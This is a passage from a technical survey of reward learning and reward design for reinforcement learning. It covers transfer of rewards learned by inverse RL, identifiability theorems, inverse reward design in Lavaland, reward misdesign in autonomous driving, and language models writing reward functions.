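In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) tested AIRL on four simulated robots after a change of gravity. They drew 20 gravity settings at random, from about half to almost twice the Earth's, and picked one for each attempt. As the agent trained, they checked how often the learned reward matched the true reward in indicating whether the policy had just improved. Chance would give about 50% agreement. AIRL's state-only reward reached 57% on the ant, 29% on the half-cheetah, 56% on the hopper and 61% on the walker.

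They blame forgetting as well as shaping. The discriminator has to learn continually because the policy it classifies keeps improving. By the end of training, it can tell a good policy from the expert but can no longer recognise a bad one. In a test with GAIL on the half-cheetah, the final discriminators gave clumsy behaviour a higher reward than skilled behaviour. Such a reward misleads an agent that starts from scratch in a new environment, because the agent is clumsy at first. Fu and colleagues had noticed the problem and trained their discriminator on experience from the previous 20 rounds to reduce it.

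Luo and colleagues' own method, DARL, saves a copy of the discriminator every five rounds and averages the rewards from all the copies. It also passes states and actions through encoders that remove information useful for predicting the next state. With both steps, the agreement rose to between 91% and 94%, and agents learned about as well as with the true reward. Without the removal step, the half-cheetah's reward still worked under the original gravity but not after gravity changed. Removing too much information also did harm, because some of it was useful. Users therefore have to tune how much the encoders remove, which is difficult when the later environments are unknown.

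In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attribute poor transfer to the training algorithm. They learned rewards with AIRL and PPO, then used those rewards to train agents in the new environment with SAC, which reuses old experience. They tested three maze transfers and two ant transfers, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. In all five, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly.

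This may help explain the gravity results, since Luo and colleagues trained all their agents with PPO. But PPO learned well from the true reward in those tasks, so the choice of algorithm in the new environment cannot fully explain the results.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that AIRL's theory is sound for large environments. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, let I be the identity matrix, and let |S| be the number of states. They claim that a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if

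rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

and they show that large random matrices almost always meet this condition. The two-state example is a counterexample to the claim. Its matrix has rank 1, as the condition demands, and yet the reversed reward fits the expert perfectly. The random matrices are also a poor model of a maze or a robot, where one step leads only to nearby states. The experimental results do not depend on this argument, and they are the stronger part of the paper.

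### No guarantee after a small change

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) studied what unlimited demonstrations could establish about rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. They showed that if the expert acts partly at random in one of two standard ways, exactly two kinds of change to the reward cannot be detected from the demonstrations. The first is potential-based shaping. The second, which they call S′-redistribution, changes the rewards for an action's individual outcomes but keeps the action's average reward the same.

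While the agent stays in the training environment and keeps the same discount factor, all the rewards that fit the demonstrations rank policies in the same order, so the differences between them don't matter. After the dynamics change, redistribution of reward can lead the agent to learn a much worse policy.

In the cleaning robot example, now without the chair or any shaping, driving forward from "near" succeeds with probability 0.8 on floorboards, so the true reward for it averages 0.8. A false reward that gives 4 for docking and −12 for slipping has the same average, 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.8, so the expert's behaviour on floorboards is equally consistent with both. On a carpet where driving succeeds with probability 0.7, the false reward averages 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8. Waiting gives 0, so the optimal policy under the false reward is never to dock.

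The same failure can follow a smaller change in dynamics, because the incorrect rewards can be larger. If the probability falls only from 0.8 to 0.79, rewards of 17 and −64 have the same effect. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, the learned reward function could give an action any average reward.

Skalse and Abate extended the result with a measure of distance between reward functions, based on how much return an agent could lose by optimising one in place of the other. Even if the dynamics change in only one state, two rewards that fit the same demonstrations can be as far apart as the measure allows. They illustrate this with a grid on which the agent slips diagonally, so a move to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Two rewards can both make right the best direction on this grid, but lead the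 agent in opposite directions once the slipping stops.

They prove a similar result for the discount factor. Suppose an agent can go straight to a goal or pass through another state on the way, and the reward adds 9 for entering that state and subtracts 10 for leaving it. At γ = 0.9 these two terms cancel, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. At γ = 0.8 they favor the detour by 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1. Booth and colleagues found that changing the discount factor could almost completely reorder a ranking of hand-written rewards, and learned rewards can have the same problem.

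These theorems describe the worst case and don't predict what an algorithm will typically learn. No reasonable algorithm would use reward values of 17 and −64 to explain a robot that docks. Skalse and Abate point out that an algorithm that favors simple rewards could do much better if the true reward is also simple. Redistribution is also impossible if the learned reward does not take the next state as input, although shaping can still be stored by state and action, as in the left/right example. A state-only reward is less exposed to both problems, but it cannot represent goals that concern actions.

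In another respect, the theorems are too optimistic, because they assume that the algorithm's model of the expert is correct. Skalse and Abate find that the usual models of experts tolerate very little error. If an algorithm assumes a perfectly optimal expert, no departure from that assumption is safe. If it assumes one of the two standard kinds of randomness, and the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong about the amount of randomness but not its form. Real people are unlikely to fit any of these models exactly.

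### Demonstrations from a second environment

Demonstrations under different dynamics can remove some of the ambiguity. In the left/right example, an expert who also gave demonstrations after the swap would go right, which rules out the stored reward that favours left.

For rewards that depend on the state and action, earlier researchers had found out when two experts with the same goal are enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit the exact condition to Rolland and colleagues:

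rank[E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1

The matrices P₀ and P₁ hold the transition probabilities of the two environments, with one row for each state-action pair, and E matches each pair to its state. The columns of E − γP₀ span all the reward shaping that demonstrations in the first environment would not reveal, and those of E − γP₁ do the same for the second. If the condition holds, adding a constant is the only change to the reward that neither set of demonstrations would reveal. An algorithm that knew both experts' policies perfectly could then recover a reward that transfers to any dynamics.

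Real algorithms learn from a finite number of demonstrations, so they know the experts' policies only approximately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that satisfying the rank condition may then not ensure that a learned reward transfers. They add a second environment to the two-state example. In this second environment, one action in one state very slightly affects what happens next. This satisfies the condition, but the reversed reward still explains both experts almost perfectly and fails when reused in the new environment.

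They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ, which measures how differently the two environments hide shaping. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, an agent that optimises this reward under any dynamics loses at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and on the assumed randomness of the experts. The bound at an angle of 10° is about 66 times as large as at 90°, so two very similar environments are of little use. The constants are also unfavourable. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and the usual form of randomness, one factor in the bound is 4¹², almost 17 million. The researchers acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that better ones may be possible.

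Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also guarantee that, with a single expert, the agent's loss stays small if the dynamics change only a little. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because the assumptions differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards of limited size that do not depend on the next state, which excludes the robot's rewards of 17 and −64. Skalse and Abate put no limit on the size of rewards, so even a tiny change in the dynamics can reverse which behavior a learned reward ranks higher. Engineers can often justify such a limit, so the local guarantee is probably closer to practice, although its constants are no better.

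One experiment tested the effect of the angle by learning rewards from two experts on a windy grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. It then used those rewards to train agents in a south wind, and in still air with the actions shifted round. The stronger the wind, the more the two training environments differed, and the better the learned rewards transferred. The experiment used between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations from each expert, even though the grid was very small.

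An agent in continual learning already gets such variety from the different environments it meets, but someone still has to provide demonstrations in each one, always with the same goal. Nolle and colleagues' parking tasks would help less than one might expect from four tasks, because the car responds to its controls in the same way in all of them, and mainly its stopping place and the direction it has to face change.

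## A navigation reward that says nothing about unseen terrain

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from an expert's behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) applies similar reasoning to a reward function that a designer has written. In the paper's example, a robot must reach a target across dirt paths and lawns. The designer, Alice, rewards it for getting there quickly and for staying off the grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function does not penalise it. When lava later lies on the shortest route, the robot drives into it.

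Alice's reward worked on every map she had in mind. A reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the omission doesn't show that she is indifferent to lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, and interpret it based on the environment she wrote it for.

### From the written reward to the true one

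The method describes each path ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps and the number of cells of each terrain. The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, w·φ(ξ). Alice wrote the weights w̃, but they differ from the true weights w*, which describe what she wants. The agent is given w̃ and the training environment M̃, and infers w* in three steps before it plans.

1. It works out how an agent would behave in training under the written weights, and records the average features of that behaviour, φ̃.
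2. It assumes that Alice tends to write weights that lead to good behaviour in training: P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃). The number β describes how reliable she is. At β = 0 she writes weights at random.
3. It applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each possible set of true weights: P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w). Here P(w) is the belief before seeing the written reward, and Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written.
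4. It draws a set of weights wᵢ from this distribution and chooses the path with the best worst case, arg max over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is 0 whatever reward Alice writes. The lava weight is multiplied by 0 in the exponential and in every term of Z̃(w), so it drops out of the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing the reward doesn't change the agent's belief about lava. Adding more training maps without lava would make no difference. The agent does learn about grass, because some weights would have sent the robot across the lawns, and Alice did not choose those.

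*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) offers one way to think about this kind of uncertainty. A designer who could specify her own preferences given enough time has almost none, so she is unsure which specification matches them.

### Three steps or seven

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step. A 3-step path to the target crosses a lava cell, while a 7-step path avoids it.

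| Lava weight | 3-step path | 7-step path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −7 |
| −10 | −13 | −7 |
| Worst case | −13 | −7 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally uses a lava weight of 0 and crosses the lava. A cautious robot that thinks the weight could be either 0 or −10 compares the worst-case returns, −13 for crossing and −7 for going round, and goes round. Uncertainty alone would not keep a robot out of the lava, because one that maximised expected return would still cross if it gave the −10 weight a probability below 0.4.

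With the same numbers, suppose that Alice could have written either weight, that both are equally likely to be the true one, that β = 1, and that the robot always takes the best path under the written reward. On maps without lava, both rewards lead to the same path, so Alice is equally likely to write either, whichever weight is the true one. The probability that the true weight is −10 therefore stays at 50%.

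If she had instead trained the robot on the map with the two paths, writing 0 would have sent it through the lava. She would write 0 with probability e⁻¹³ / (e⁻¹³ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.0025 if the true weight were −10, and with probability e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.98 if it were 0. A written 0 would then lower the probability that the true weight is −10 from 50% to about 0.25%.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared how often two robots entered lava, one using the method and one following the written reward literally.

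In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava that never came on in training. Another version gave it two sensors that agreed about every cell in training, but in the tests one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. Alice's reward could have relied on either sensor without changing the robot's behaviour in training, so the cautious robot headed for a target on which both agreed. In both versions, inverse reward design kept the robot off the lava more often than the literal reading did.

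Two harder versions had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 noisy readings for each cell, and Alice wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted her reward directly to the readings, and inverse reward design did about as well as in the simpler versions. In the other, they first used a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and every method did much worse. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled a lava cell as the target.

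The researchers generated the written rewards themselves, so these experiments test the inference and planning but don't provide evidence about how people write rewards.

### Caution towards everything new

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids a pot of gold if it has never seen one, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If the unknown cell on the short path might be worth 10 or −10, that path's worst case is still −13, so the robot takes the longer one. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim more generally as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible weights, which also rules out the gold. This is a serious drawback in continual learning, where later tasks may depend on things that earlier tasks did not contain.

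The result also depends on which reference point is assigned a reward of zero. Suppose lava may be worth 10 more or 10 less than dirt. If dirt is set to 0, the worst case for lava is −10, so the robot chooses dirt. Setting lava to 0 instead makes the worst case for dirt −10, so the robot chooses lava. The best reference point in Lavaland was the average features of the training behaviour, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps, which a designer who doesn't know the later tasks can't assume.

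An agent could ask about whatever it is unsure of instead of avoiding it. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of an assistant that buys flights. Alice adjusts its reward until it picks a $7 non-stop flight. She would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight but forgets to include this, because the assistant never wrongly picked an overnight flight. Her final reward shows only that the $7 flight was best. The active method offers her two other rewards, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the assistant learns something about overnight flights that her original reward did not reveal.

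The method selects the question whose answer is expected to be most informative. In tests with simulated designers, even small random questions led to better choices in new environments than plain inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Selected questions did better still. But all the questions concerned behaviour in a single training environment. If that environment has no lava, rewards that differ only in their lava weight lead to the same behaviour, so the answers cannot distinguish between them. Someone still has to anticipate lava and include it in the training environment.

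A designer with several training environments can gain information in another way. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each one and combined the rewards as independent pieces of evidence:

P(w | all written rewards) ∝ P(w) × ∏ᵢ P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ)

This suits a sequence of tasks, since each reward only has to work in the environment it was written for. Designers usually tune one reward for all environments together, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Across a grid task and a robot-arm task, people who wrote separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. In environments not used for design, the resulting behaviour also fell short of the best possible reward by 69.8% less.

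Participants in the grid study had to reproduce paths the researchers showed them, so they never had to work out what they wanted. In further tests, the advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and small otherwise. Ratner and colleagues planned with the average of the plausible rewards, which avoids excessive caution but loses the protection against lava. For terrain missing from every environment, that average comes entirely from the prior.

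### Recognising that something is new

The robot can treat lava as a possible risk only if lava looks different from familiar ground, and the classifier removed much of that difference before the inference began. The form of the reward can cause a similar problem. If the robot's input for each cell were amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three might not be able to give every terrain the right value, in which case the candidate rewards would not include the true one.

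Mindermann and colleagues asked only about rewards that were weighted sums of features, yet could infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. The inference uses the behaviour that each reward produces, so the rewards in the questions need not have the same form as the true reward. However, the candidate rewards must include one close to the true reward.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a correction, computed by a neural network, to the written reward. The designer doesn't need a list of features to weigh. In each round, an agent trains on the corrected reward, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. The network then learns from these comparisons. It mostly lowers the reward for behaviour the person rejected, and leaves the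 written reward unchanged where it already matches the person's preferences.

Unlike inverse reward design, this method does not assume that the written reward led to nearly optimal behaviour in training. In one test task, the written reward was the average speed of traffic, and the automated cars learned to block a slip road so that nobody could join the motorway. The other tasks were pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and watering tomatoes in a small grid. The method matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, although the comparisons it learned from came from the true reward and not from people.

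However, the repair comes late for lava, because a person can't reject a drive through it until the agent has produced one, at least in simulation. Inverse reward design is meant to prevent the first such drive.

### The cost of the inference

To compute Z̃(w) exactly, the agent would have to work out the behaviour produced by every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it in two ways. The first samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The second treats the written reward as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. They still describe planning as a bottleneck and leave larger environments to later work.

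Small questions make the sum much shorter, because Alice chooses from only a handful of rewards. Mindermann and colleagues also computed the behaviour for a pool of rewards in advance, so the agent did not have to plan while Alice was answering. Questions in which she set some weights herself needed more computation, but took at most a few seconds on one graphics processor. The problems were small, and most used a million candidate rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid the probability distribution, but they must retrain the agent in each round.

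### Driving rewards tuned on training scenarios

In practice, reward designers tune a single reward and rarely keep a distribution over the rewards they might have intended. Ratner and colleagues give the example of a designer who works on a self-driving car in clear weather and forgets that the car should slow down on wet roads. Nolle and colleagues' parking reward, tuned on perpendicular spaces, had a similar gap.

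*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. It found that all eight teams who described their design process had used trial and error, and it judged that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping. Some rewards encouraged the car to stay in the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the ten papers the review examined more closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight explicitly separated it from the true goal.

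Trial and error removes faults that show up in training, which may be why the review found no blatant loopholes in the driving that the papers reported. But other faults remain. The reviewers compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those, the car that crashed had the higher return.

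The reviewers also calculated how often a car could crash before driving became worse than staying parked. In an example from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, so driving is the better choice as long as the car crashes on fewer than one drive in six. Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, driving remained the better choice at up to 2,000 times the crash rate the reviewers estimated for drunk 16- to 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

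Designers might keep the penalty for crashing low because an agent that drives badly at first could respond to a high penalty by never moving. But a penalty that suits a beginner is too low for a skilled driver. The reviewers suggest fixing the true penalty in advance, starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the agent improves. They also accept trial and error for shaping terms that designers keep separate from the true reward.

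### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

A reward can also be tuned to the algorithm that learns from it. Booth and colleagues tested this in their food-and-water grid with 107 reward functions that participants wrote, all of which gave the right optimal policy in easy layouts. They trained four algorithms on each reward and compared the resulting rankings by the success metric.

| Algorithms compared | Rank correlation |
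|---|---|
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

A reward's rank with one algorithm was a poor predictor of its rank with another. With one of the rewards, the agent was free of hunger for about 232,000 steps over all of training under DDQN, but for only 107 under A2C. When only Q-learning's learning rate changed, the correlation between reward rankings was 0.11 across the larger set of 5,196 rewards.

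Their study of 30 people designing rewards for the grid also checked for this kind of overfitting. Participants could change the reward, the algorithm and the hyperparameters, had to train at least three agents, and could win $10 if their final agent was among the ten best. On average they tried 4.1 different rewards. The researchers then trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward each participant had tried, in place of the participant's own algorithm and settings. They counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier reward beat it by at least 20,000 hunger-free steps with any of the three algorithms. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted. The other eight were excluded because they had tried only one reward or submitted one that failed even in easy layouts.

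The measure is easy to meet, because the threshold was only 2% of the million training steps and an earlier reward had three chances to pass it. But some of the differences were far larger. One participant first tried rewards of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1 for the four combinations of hunger and thirst, which gave about 138,000 hunger-free steps with DDQN. The final choice of −5, 15, 5 and 100 gave about 1,000. The second set is roughly the first multiplied by 100. Such scaling preserves the optimal policy, so much of the loss may have come from how DDQN handles large numbers.

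Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many participants wrote rewards that worked in one layout and failed in another. But the study also casts doubt on the method's model of the designer. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was in itself, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither, which made drinking water forever the optimal policy. Inverse reward design assumes that the behaviour a reward produces in training is roughly what the designer wanted, so applying it here would mean treating the endless drinking as evidence about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors for future work.

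*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) points out that a researcher who tunes hyperparameters in a simulator can throw away failed runs, which an agent that has to learn after deployment cannot do.

### Scoring a reward without training an agent

Designers could avoid fitting a reward to one algorithm by judging it before any agent learns from it. Muslimani and colleagues do this by comparing the reward's ranking of behaviours with a person's. If there are no ties, their score is

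(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that both rank the same way and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. Take the driving example and add a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 4, which puts it above staying parked, whereas most people would rather stay parked. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Potential-based shaping does not affect the score if the behaviours in each pair start from the same state.

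The researchers tested the score with 11 practitioners, who chose the better of two rewards for the food-and-water grid. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. A plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. The ranking used in place of an expert's preferences came from the success metric, so it contained no human error. The researchers judged which reward was better by averaging results over three algorithms and many settings, which guards against the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found.

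The score covers only the behaviours that people have ranked. Muslimani and colleagues warn that examples from one part of an environment may not reveal a reward function's faults in other parts. If none of the examples includes lava, two reward functions with very different lava weights get the same score.

After studying how people choose a reward, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how people tune one in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. All of them watched 15 pairs of clips and saw which clip in each pair an expert preferred, along with the return that their current weights gave to each clip. Six of them also saw the score. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group that saw the score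 and 20% for the group that didn't.

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the study had very few participants. Judging from the reported average and standard error, one of the five people without the score designed a reward that worked almost every time, while the other four designed rewards that almost never worked. Both groups also designed and tested their rewards on the same task, so the study does not show whether the better rewards would work on a different one. The researchers left out tools that use language models to write rewards, because most of them train an agent for each proposal and are too slow for an interactive study. Tuning by hand was laborious even with the score. Participants who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

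## Making a new reward function for each task

Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design both aim to find one reward function that stays right when the environment changes. A designer can instead make a new reward function for each task. *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* (Guo, Singh and Lewis, 2013) describes an agent that makes its own reward function for each new task, using experience from earlier tasks. More recently, researchers have used language models to make these reward functions.

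### Objective and internal rewards

Guo and colleagues use two reward functions. The objective reward defines the task, much like a success metric that gives a score at every step. The agent plans or learns with the internal reward. The designer cares only about the objective reward and can choose whatever internal reward leads the agent to earn the most objective reward.

The optimal internal reward is like the best reward function R* defined earlier, with the objective reward as the success metric. For an agent A in an environment M, it is

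Rⁱ* = arg max E[Uᵒ(h)], with h ∼ ⟨A(Rⁱ), M⟩

Here A(Rⁱ) is the agent with internal reward Rⁱ, h is the history of states and actions it produces in M, and Uᵒ(h) is the objective reward it collects over that history. The maximum is over all internal rewards the designer is willing to consider. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues had introduced this framework in evolutionary terms, with evolution favouring reward functions that lead to success across environments.

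Because the agent appears in the formula, the answer depends on its limits as well as on the task. An agent with unlimited computing power would find the optimal policy from the objective reward alone. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied agents with limited computing power. Their simulated bird looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, and the objective reward is 1 for each worm it eats. When the bird eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If it plans two steps ahead and the worm is further away than that, every plan has a predicted reward of 0, so the bird moves at random.

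Sorg and colleagues added a bonus of 1 − 1/n for an action that the bird last took n steps ago in the same place. An action last taken 2 steps ago earns 0.5 and one last taken 20 steps ago earns 0.95, so the bird searches systematically. They tuned the weights of the bonus and the worm separately for each planning depth. The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the bird does no planning, or at depth 8 or more, where it can foresee a worm from anywhere. Between those depths the bonus helped a lot, in some cases as much as looking two steps further ahead.

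In another experiment the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could not see the worm until it reached it.

| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 0.0000086 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 |
| Agent that also keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 |

The best internal reward gave the search bonus almost seven times the weight of eating. Anyone who mistook it for the designer's goal would conclude that the bird was mainly meant to search. Unlike potential-based shaping, an internal reward may deliberately change the optimal policy to compensate for a particular agent's limitations. The same reward could therefore hold back an agent with better sensors. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that a reward's rank under one algorithm hardly predicts its rank under another.

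### Learning the reward from earlier tasks

Guo and colleagues used a similar maze with a shelter as well as food. The shelter breaks with probability 0.1 at each step and stays broken until the agent returns to it. Each task has its own objective reward, with a bonus e (between 0 and 1) for eating and a penalty b (between −1 and 0) for every step the shelter is broken. The agent should roam if only food matters and stay at the shelter if only the shelter matters. It planned two steps ahead, using an internal reward that added one term to the objective reward: θ times a bonus for visiting places it had not been to recently. A positive θ encourages roaming and a negative θ discourages it.

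The researchers searched for the best θ for each combination of e and b. With b at −1, the best θ was −0.96 for e = 0.7 and 0.40 for e = 0.8, so a small change in the task reversed what the internal reward should encourage.

Their agent learns a reward mapping, a function f that turns the objective reward of a new task into a starting value for θ:

1. When a task begins, the agent sets θ to f(e, b).
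2. During the task it keeps adjusting θ with the method that Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) introduced in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. The method estimates how a small change in the internal reward would affect the objective reward, and shifts θ in the direction that helps.
3. When the task ends, the agent stores e, b and the final θ as an example and updates f, which is a weighted average of past examples in which similar tasks count more.

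They compared it with three other agents. A conventional agent planned with the objective reward. A non-transfer agent began each task with the objective reward and adjusted θ from there. A sequential-transfer agent began each task with the internal reward it had at the end of the previous one. Of the three, this agent is the closest to reusing a reward tuned for one parking space on the next.

The agents went through 100 sequences of 200 tasks, with average task lengths of 50, 200 and 500 steps. Reward mapping did best at every length and the conventional agent did worst, though the paper shows the scores only in charts. Sequential transfer did better than non-transfer when tasks lasted about 50 steps, but worse when they lasted about 500. A reward function carried over from the previous task helps if the next task is similar, but after a long task it has adapted more thoroughly to the old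 one, and the agent spends many steps undoing that. Reward mapping also stayed ahead when every agent had the same computing time per decision, so the others could not catch up by planning more.

The mapping was still crude after 50 tasks. For b = −1 and e = 0.7, it gave θ = 0.07, but the best value was −0.96. A weighted average of neighbouring tasks smooths over a sharp boundary like this one, so the agent has to correct the error during the task.

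In a second experiment, the researchers sent packets through a computer network, with objective rewards that weighted delay, lost packets and power use differently from task to task. They also varied the dynamics by changing the probabilities of packets' destinations, which they gave to the mapping as extra inputs. Reward mapping performed best whether the rewards, the dynamics or both changed. A rival method that picked a policy from a library of old ones came second when only the rewards changed, which is the case it was designed for.

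These agents had a lot of help, because they knew the dynamics perfectly and learned the exact parameters of each new objective reward the moment it began. The list of things that could earn reward also never changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' lava would need a new entry on that list, and no earlier example would show what to do with it.

### Rewards written by language models

A language model can work from a description of the task in words, so nobody has to list in advance the numbers that might vary. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 such a description along with the simulator's source code, leaving out any existing reward function. The rest is a loop:

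1. The language model proposes 16 reward functions as Python code.
2. A new agent trains on each one that runs.
3. A success metric scores the trained policies.
4. The language model gets back the best reward function, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and repeated the whole search five times, generating up to 400 reward functions per task. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. If anything, the comparison favoured the experts, because the hyperparameters had been tuned for their rewards. Removing the record of individual reward terms lowered average scores by 28.6% on one of the two groups of tasks.

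Language models make some of the same mistakes as people when they write reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found two common mistakes in model-written rewards for small grid puzzles. Some models got the simulator's interface wrong, and some wrote bonuses that the agent could collect repeatedly without finishing, like the cleaning robot that waits beside the chair. The researchers added warnings triggered by the results of short training runs, for example when the shaped reward is high but success is rare. On a puzzle with a key, a door and a goal, success reached 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without shaping.

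Revision may contribute less than this suggests. When the first request included the same general advice, revision gave no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models and two puzzles. Much of the gain seems to come from telling the model about typical mistakes before it starts.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published reward-design methods on 21 simulated control tasks. Its benchmark, BIRD, implements these and eight other methods as settings of one common program, so that differences in the surrounding code do not distort comparisons. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards instead of only the current best, was strongest overall, and the other five were hard to tell apart.

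They also switched 30 individual design choices on and off. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the highest return under the proposed reward, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- scoring candidates by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation

If all 30 choices were useless, just under one on average would still look clearly helpful at the 95% level by chance, so one of the four may be a fluke. Most of the other 26 came from published methods whose designers had reason to think they worked. Advice about designing rewards also seems to carry over poorly from one task to the next.

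The rewards themselves are not good candidates for reuse. The researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reference reward, using a metric that ignores potential-based shaping. The first proposals were already much closer to the reference than random rewards were. After five rounds on ten robot-arm tasks, the distance had fallen significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and risen in ten. Closeness to the reference also did not predict the score, with correlations of −0.08 and +0.08 in two groups of tasks. The search finds rewards that train good policies in one environment with one learning algorithm, but it does not do so by converging on the reference reward.

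### A success test for every task

Ma and colleagues' loop can only select for what its success metric measures, and they acknowledge that the metric may miss what people want or may not exist. In one test, they replaced the metric with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The final gait was a little slower, but most of the 20 users preferred it.

Even when the reward is new, the metric used to judge it can contain an old assumption. The parking simulator's default success test, for example, fails a car that faces the wrong way. However many new rewards a language model wrote for parallel parking, a search that used this test would reject every one that trained cars to park in reverse, so someone has to notice that the test no longer suits the task.

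In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had a language model write code for the metrics too, based on a description of the system and the goal. They then chose among the candidate rewards by a vote across three sets of metrics. The best rewards from ten searches were about as good as those from *Eureka*, which used metrics written by people. But the average search did better on most tasks when they supplied their own metrics.

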